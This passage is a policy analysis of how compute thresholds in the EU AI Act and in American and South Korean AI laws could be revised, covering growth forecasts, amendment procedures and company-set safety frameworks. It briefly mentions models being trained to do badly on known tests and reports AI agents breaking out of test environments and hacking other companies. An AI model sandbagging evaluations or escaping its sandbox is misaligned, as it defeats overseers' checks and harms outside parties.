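The forecasts strengthen Erben and colleagues' argument for a higher threshold, which is that 10^25 FLOP covers too many older models for the Commission's staff to assess. Kumar and Manning mention hiring more staff and lightening the duties for less risky models as other ways to respond to the growing number of models.

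If the threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still meet the legal test if it was as capable as the best models. But the presumption would no longer apply, so the Commission would have to notice the model and show that it met the test. This makes a higher threshold less dangerous, but the change would save staff time only if few such models appeared.

The argument for lowering the threshold is that better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, and that a dangerous capability, such as helping someone write malicious software, remains dangerous after better models come out. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, say that lowering the threshold as fast as algorithms improve would keep it tied to a constant level of capability. They add that developers can also improve a model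 after its main training run, and that earlier research estimated these gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute.

Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve, because defenders use AI too, and if society adapts to a capability, it takes a more capable model to pose the same risk. They add that better algorithms put any given level of capability within reach of start-ups and universities, so a falling threshold would burden more and more people with few resources.

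The two aims lead to very different thresholds. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching the capability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take only about 4 × 10^23 three years later, which is close to the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all. To keep pace with the largest training runs instead, growing 4.5-fold a year, the threshold would have to rise to about 9 × 10^26, some 2,000 times higher.

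The Act's wording favours the higher one. Heim and Koessler argue that "the most advanced" models must mean a group that changes over time, because legislators who meant a particular date would have named it. The Commission later adopted the same reading in its guidelines. However, Article 51(3) also lists algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to amend the figure. Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10^25 operations, but they don't change what a model trained with that many can do. Raising the threshold for that reason would cover fewer companies but increase risk.

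If the threshold rises with the largest training runs, the Commission will have to rely on designation for efficient models like V3. Erben and colleagues accept this. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would cover many old models unless the Commission also added a condition such as a development date. They are more concerned about a shift towards using little compute to improve existing models after training. If most progress came that way, compute would stop predicting capability and no compute threshold would work. They saw no sign of this shift when they wrote, but thought the link between the main training run and capability had already weakened.

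### A tenfold rise every 18 months

If training compute grows g-fold a year, it rises tenfold in 12 / log10(g) months. At 4.5-fold, the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues report for 2018 to 2024, that takes 18.4 months. A threshold of 10^25 set in December 2023 would have needed to rise to 10^26 by the middle of 2025 to keep its place relative to the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 in October 2025, so by this measure their figure was already slightly low. By January 2027 the equivalent would be 10^27.

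The table shows how much training compute would grow during several revision times if it grows four-fold or five-fold a year. The rows for delegated acts exclude the Commission's preparation time.

| Revision | Time | Growth in training compute meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, usual objection period | 4 months | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| Delegated act, extended objection period | 7 months | 2.2 to 2.6 times |
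| The Digital Omnibus | 8 months | 2.5 to 2.9 times |
| EPA's 2024 limit for fine particles | 35 months | 57 to 109 times |
| EU limit for deoxynivalenol in cereals | 6 years 9 months | More than 10,000 times |

The formal steps of a delegated act are fast enough. A new threshold would fall behind by less than half an order of magnitude while the Parliament and the Council considered it, and the Commission could allow for that in advance. The main risk is slow preparation. The Commission spent years preparing most of its food limits, and a compute threshold that took even two years to prepare would be out of date by a factor of 16 to 25 by the time it was ready. The 16 months since Bertuzzi first reported the planned update would have been enough to complete the formal steps twice, even with the longest objection period.

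Growth has been less regular than in this calculation. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest of 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25. Developers may also have trained larger models without disclosing the compute. Over three years the errors should partly cancel out, and the forecasts for the end of 2026 fit the trend. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is two models above 10^27 FLOP, with a range of zero to five, which is close to the four models above 10^25 at the end of 2023.

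### Regular reviews and self-adjusting thresholds

Erben and colleagues suggest that the Commission and technical experts review the threshold twice a year. The reviewers would look at how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Because training compute roughly doubles every six months, they would have to set a figure that suits both the start and the end of the six months. The Commission would also publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall, so that companies planning training runs could anticipate changes.

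The study also suggests a minimum time between changes and an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. If only one approach can be chosen, it leans towards a permanent expert body that follows the evidence continuously, because a committee that meets occasionally can miss a trend. But the Commission would still have to decide after each review whether to change the number. Twice-yearly amendments would also overlap, since a delegated act can take seven months to pass through its formal steps and the next review would begin before the last figure was in force. A review that usually ended without an amendment would be more workable, and would at least oblige the Commission to explain why it was keeping the number.

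A threshold that adjusts automatically would not need repeated decisions to update it. One version would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning forecast that this rule would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with an interval of roughly 6 to 35. They also forecast that the number of new models above any fixed threshold will keep growing each year. A stable count would let the Commission plan its staffing, and 14 to 16 is within the range of 10 to 20 top models that Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify.

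Under this rule, one company's duties would depend on another's training run, and developers often keep their compute secret. Kumar and Manning describe a variant that partly solves this problem, in which the regulator fixes the reference model at the start of each three-month period. But a training run can last up to six months, so the threshold could still change during one. The rule would also miss efficient models, as a fixed figure does. At first it would have been stricter than the Act, because a tenth of Gemini Ultra's compute is 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

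Another version would raise the threshold by a set multiple every year. Companies would know the figure long in advance, but it would be too high or too low whenever growth in training compute departed from the trend. For example, a fourfold increase in 2024 would have moved the threshold from 10^25 to 4 × 10^25, above the training compute of the largest 2024 model in Kumar and Manning's data. Heim and Koessler conclude that even a self-adjusting threshold needs a regulator who can correct it.

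The Commission could also supplement compute with a direct measure of capability. A companion study in the research centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining a varied set of benchmarks into one or a few overall scores to identify models with high-impact capabilities. Such scores are closer to the legal test than compute is, and Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to add benchmarks. But a company can train a model to do badly on a known test, and the scores are available only after training. Heim and Koessler would therefore keep compute as the first filter and use capability tests to decide the next steps.

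It is less certain that the Commission could replace the number with a formula. Its power to "amend the thresholds" may be broad enough, but the more a formula changed which companies the Act covers, the easier it would be to argue that the Commission had altered an essential element of the law. A delegated act that listed fixed figures for the next few years, say 10^26 from one date and 4 × 10^26 from a year later, would be legally safer. The Parliament and the Council would review the whole schedule once and could veto it, as the Parliament did with the biofuel timetable in July 2026. The Commission could amend the schedule later if growth slowed.

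## Compute thresholds in American and South Korean AI law

American and South Korean authorities have mostly set their compute thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. President Biden introduced the number in an executive order in October 2023, and it has since appeared in state statutes, an export rule and a Korean presidential decree. Because the number is the same in each text, comparing them makes it easier to see how the type of legal instrument affects how hard a threshold is to revise.

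| Law | Where the figure is | Who can change it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Presidential order | The Commerce Secretary or the president | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Statute, then agency rule from 2027 | A state agency, with a board's approval | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Export rule on chips and models (US, 2025) | Agency rule | The Commerce Department | Abandoned May 2025 |
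| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Statute | The Legislature, advised each year by a state department | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025, amended 2026) | Statute | The Legislature | In force from January 2027 |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea, 2024) | Presidential decree | The president and cabinet | In force |

### The federal order and the export rule

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both figures applied only until the Commerce Secretary set others, which the Secretary was supposed to update regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept 10^26 and required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

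The threshold had lasted less than 15 months. A president can issue an executive order without a vote, public comments or a supporting record, and the next president can revoke it in the same way.

A week before the revocation, the Commerce Department had issued a rule on exports of AI chips and models. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best model whose weights were already public, so the effective threshold would have risen without amendment as open models improved.

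Most of the rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It could do this about as easily as an agency can withdraw guidance, because Congress has exempted export controls from notice and comment and from most judicial review. EPA's leaders could not drop the 2024 particle limit so easily, although it was also an agency rule.

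A later executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models, the most advanced ones, but contains no compute figure. It leaves setting one to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would write a compute threshold of 10^26 into a federal statute.

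### SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers of "covered models" to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Until 2027, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the federal figure, at a cost of more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

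From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute figures by rule and updated them every year. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each rule before it took effect. If the agency missed the first deadline, the old figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which the bill adjusted only for inflation. This would have limited its power over the compute figure too, because a model would have been covered only if its training exceeded both the agency's figure and $100 million in cost. At a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, $100 million buys 10^26 operations. If the price then halved, it would buy 2 × 10^26, and the agency could not have covered a model trained with fewer operations, however low it set its own figure. The effective threshold would have risen as computing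 got cheaper, and only the Legislature could have prevented that.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that "adaptability is critical" for such a young technology. The bill's compute figure would have been easier to revise than the one in the law he signed a year later. But Newsom objected mainly to using size and cost to decide which models to regulate, and the agency could not have fixed that by changing the figure.

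### How SB 53 lost its updating power

SB 53, the successor bill, requires much less of developers. They mainly have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysed a version that July that would have applied to "large developers", defined by the 10^26 figure until 2027. After that, the Attorney General could have redefined the term by rule every year.

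The Attorney General could not have used that power to extend the definition to developers with fewer resources, or to those well behind the frontier, without a new statute. If such developers posed a serious risk, the Attorney General had to report this to the Legislature and propose a solution. This limit addressed the fear of agency overreach that LawAI reports.

By September, legislators had replaced the power with a yearly report in which the California Department of Technology advises the Legislature on whether to change the definitions. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed independent audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish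 Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

The committee does not record what opponents disliked about the Attorney General's power. They could reasonably have objected that the same official would decide which companies the law covers and then sue those companies for violations. Giving the power to a different agency, as SB 1047 had done, would have solved that problem. Making the new agency an adviser instead also left companies with a threshold that no official can change.

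A draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, quoted in the law firm BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, had recommended more flexible thresholds that are "readily updated to avoid ossification". BCLP seems too optimistic in believing that the yearly assessment will keep the law current, because the Legislature must adopt any change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out.

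An ordinary California statute takes effect on 1 January of the year after it passes, unless two-thirds of each house vote for it to take effect immediately. If the department recommends a new figure by its first deadline, 1 January 2027, a statute adopting it would normally take effect in January 2028. At its recent pace, training compute would grow four- to five-fold in that year. An EU delegated act takes four to seven months after drafting.

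The difficulty of amending a statute depends heavily on the legislature. California's can act in about a year, which is quick for a statute. SB 53 took about that long from introduction to taking effect, and the Legislature passed two more AI safety bills in 2026. Congress replaced the Delaney Clause for pesticides seven years after the first bill to do so was introduced.

### The Department of Technology's recommendations

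The department has to review three definitions. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is someone who trains such a model, and a "large frontier developer" also has annual revenue above $500 million. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces the criteria for the review:

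- thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a duty to align with a federal definition where that suits the law's purposes
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it
- how simple the test is to apply
- whether outsiders can verify the result

These criteria partly conflict. A compute threshold is simple to apply and gives developers early warning, but outsiders can rarely verify whether a model crosses it. Outsiders can check a capability test once a model is released, which is too late to give the developer early warning. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run would give poor early warning and be hard to verify.

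The statute is clearer about which way the figure should move. The department must recommend a definition that covers models "at the frontier", which means raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. The Assembly committee also noted the case for lowering it as training becomes more efficient. In a related finding, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature states that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may become dangerous, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

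The department can also recommend a test based on capabilities or another measure instead of compute. The working group had said that policymakers should be able to replace a metric as well as update its value. Replacing the metric would be a bigger decision than changing its value, and the case for leaving it to elected legislators is stronger.

The California Department of Technology collected comments on the three definitions until 1 June 2026. It had not filed a report by August, according to the state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), and it appears not to have published its recommendations by early December.

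A compute threshold that has become too low may cause less trouble in California than in the EU. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But California's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and each of them needs only one safety framework for all its frontier models. The state's work should therefore grow more slowly than the number of models.

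A threshold that is too high is a bigger problem, because SB 53 doesn't let any official designate a model that falls below it. The European Commission has that power under EU law. DeepSeek's V3 used about a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and California would have to pass another statute to apply the law to a model like that, however capable it was.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally combined a compute threshold of 10^26 with a second test, a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the Legislature would amend it. The amending law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original text with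 one close to California's. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

About three months after enacting its law, New York changed whom it covers by dropping the cost test and tying the heavier duties to the same $500 million revenue figure as in SB 53. This doesn't show that the new text will be easy to amend, because the governor had negotiated the change before signing and nobody had to comply yet.

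The amended Act also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services that can make binding rules. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* contrasts this with California, where officials can only recommend new definitions. But the office probably can't change the 10^26 figure. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the office can adopt rules "to implement the provisions" of the Act, and the figure is part of those provisions. The federal courts stopped FDA and EPA from substituting their own numbers for statutory ones, and New York's courts also limit agencies that make policy the legislature has not authorised.

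The office can add reporting and publication requirements for companies above the threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It could probably also issue rules on how to count training compute, since the Act says only that the total includes compute used for later modifications. The European Commission's guidelines contain such counting rules.

Illinois adopted the same 10^26 figure in 2026, in the country's first law to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have had a state department recommend updated definitions, as in California, but it stalled in the Senate in May.

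The threshold is harder to raise because three states use the same figure. Crowell & Moring note that each law reaches any developer whose models people in that state can use, which includes every major developer in the world. If California alone raised its threshold to 10^27, a company with a model at 5 × 10^26 would still have to comply in New York and Illinois. All three legislatures would have to raise the threshold to free the company from all three laws, but any one of them could bring new companies under regulation by lowering it. California's department must also consider thresholds elsewhere, which gives it another reason not to change the figure.

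### South Korea's decree

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 without a compute figure. The Act imposes safety duties on developers of AI systems whose total training compute reaches a level that the president sets by decree. These developers must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor for accidents and report to the science ministry. The decree, which took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026, sets the level at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is.

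To change the figure, the science ministry would draft an amendment, consult other ministries and publish the draft for comment, normally for at least 40 days. After a legal review, the cabinet would consider it and the president would sign it. The National Assembly doesn't vote on the amendment and has no veto like the European Parliament's, though it could pass a law to override the decree. An assembly committee can also tell the government that a decree conflicts with the Act.

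The original decree took effect 71 days after the ministry formally published it for comment on 12 November 2025. Training compute grows by roughly a third in that time. However, the ministry had already released a draft in September, and it had to finish before the Act came into force. Without such a deadline, an amendment might take much longer.

Like SB 1047, South Korea's law uses compute to determine who has duties and leaves the amount to the executive. The Korean law gives the executive more freedom, because the California agency would have needed the approval of the Board of Frontier Models and could not have changed the cost test. To help Korean AI companies, the government could raise the threshold without the Assembly's agreement, but it would have to do so publicly.

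### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, including its own thresholds. Twelve companies already had such documents, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Typical thresholds are the ability to help someone make a biological weapon and the ability to carry out AI research without people.

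Before the law, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. New York requires frameworks with the same contents and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company must therefore follow the thresholds it sets, but it can still revise them.

The company can change its framework without anyone's permission. It must review the document at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't have to announce the change beforehand, take comments or show that its reasons are good. A company about to release a model that exceeds one of its thresholds could raise the threshold, release the model, and explain both decisions within 30 days. FDA, by comparison, publishes drafts of important action levels before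 finalising them.

The law requires the framework to describe what would cause the company to update it, so a change for some other reason would at least look odd. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. But it may redact trade secrets and security details, which could make its justification for a change hard to assess.

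Supporters of this approach argue that government doesn't yet know enough to write the thresholds. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed. They would let companies design their own practices, because companies have much of the expertise, and would require the state to verify what companies report. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules. The FDA spent ten years on a single arsenic level for apple juice, which lends some support to that view.

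The main objection is the conflict of interest. A company loses revenue when it delays a model, and it is under most pressure to loosen a threshold when a model is about to cross it. Legal liability can make this worse, because a company that can be sued for exceeding a precise threshold has a reason to write a vague one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that company frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. It also urged Anthropic to reverse a change in the third version of its framework.

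The penalty alone is unlikely to deter much. One million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company 3% of its global turnover. Illinois's compulsory audits could make it harder to break a framework unnoticed. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework won't object if the company has recently weakened the framework.

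California's government has moved away from relying on companies. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, Newsom signed an order in which he asked state officials, among other things, whether independent organisations should verify the frameworks (Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026)). The officials went further in their answer, which Newsom released on 18 November, and recommended that the state "not companies themselves" set baseline standards for all AI developers, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

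State standards would prevent companies from weakening their frameworks below a common minimum, but the state would have to keep that minimum up to date. A smaller reform would require companies to publish any change to their frameworks, with their reasons, 30 days before it takes effect. Outsiders could object while the old threshold still applied, and companies could still update their frameworks much faster than an agency can change a rule. The Legislature would have to pass either reform. It will receive the Department of Technology's first recommendations around the time Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will decide whether to sign any resulting bill.
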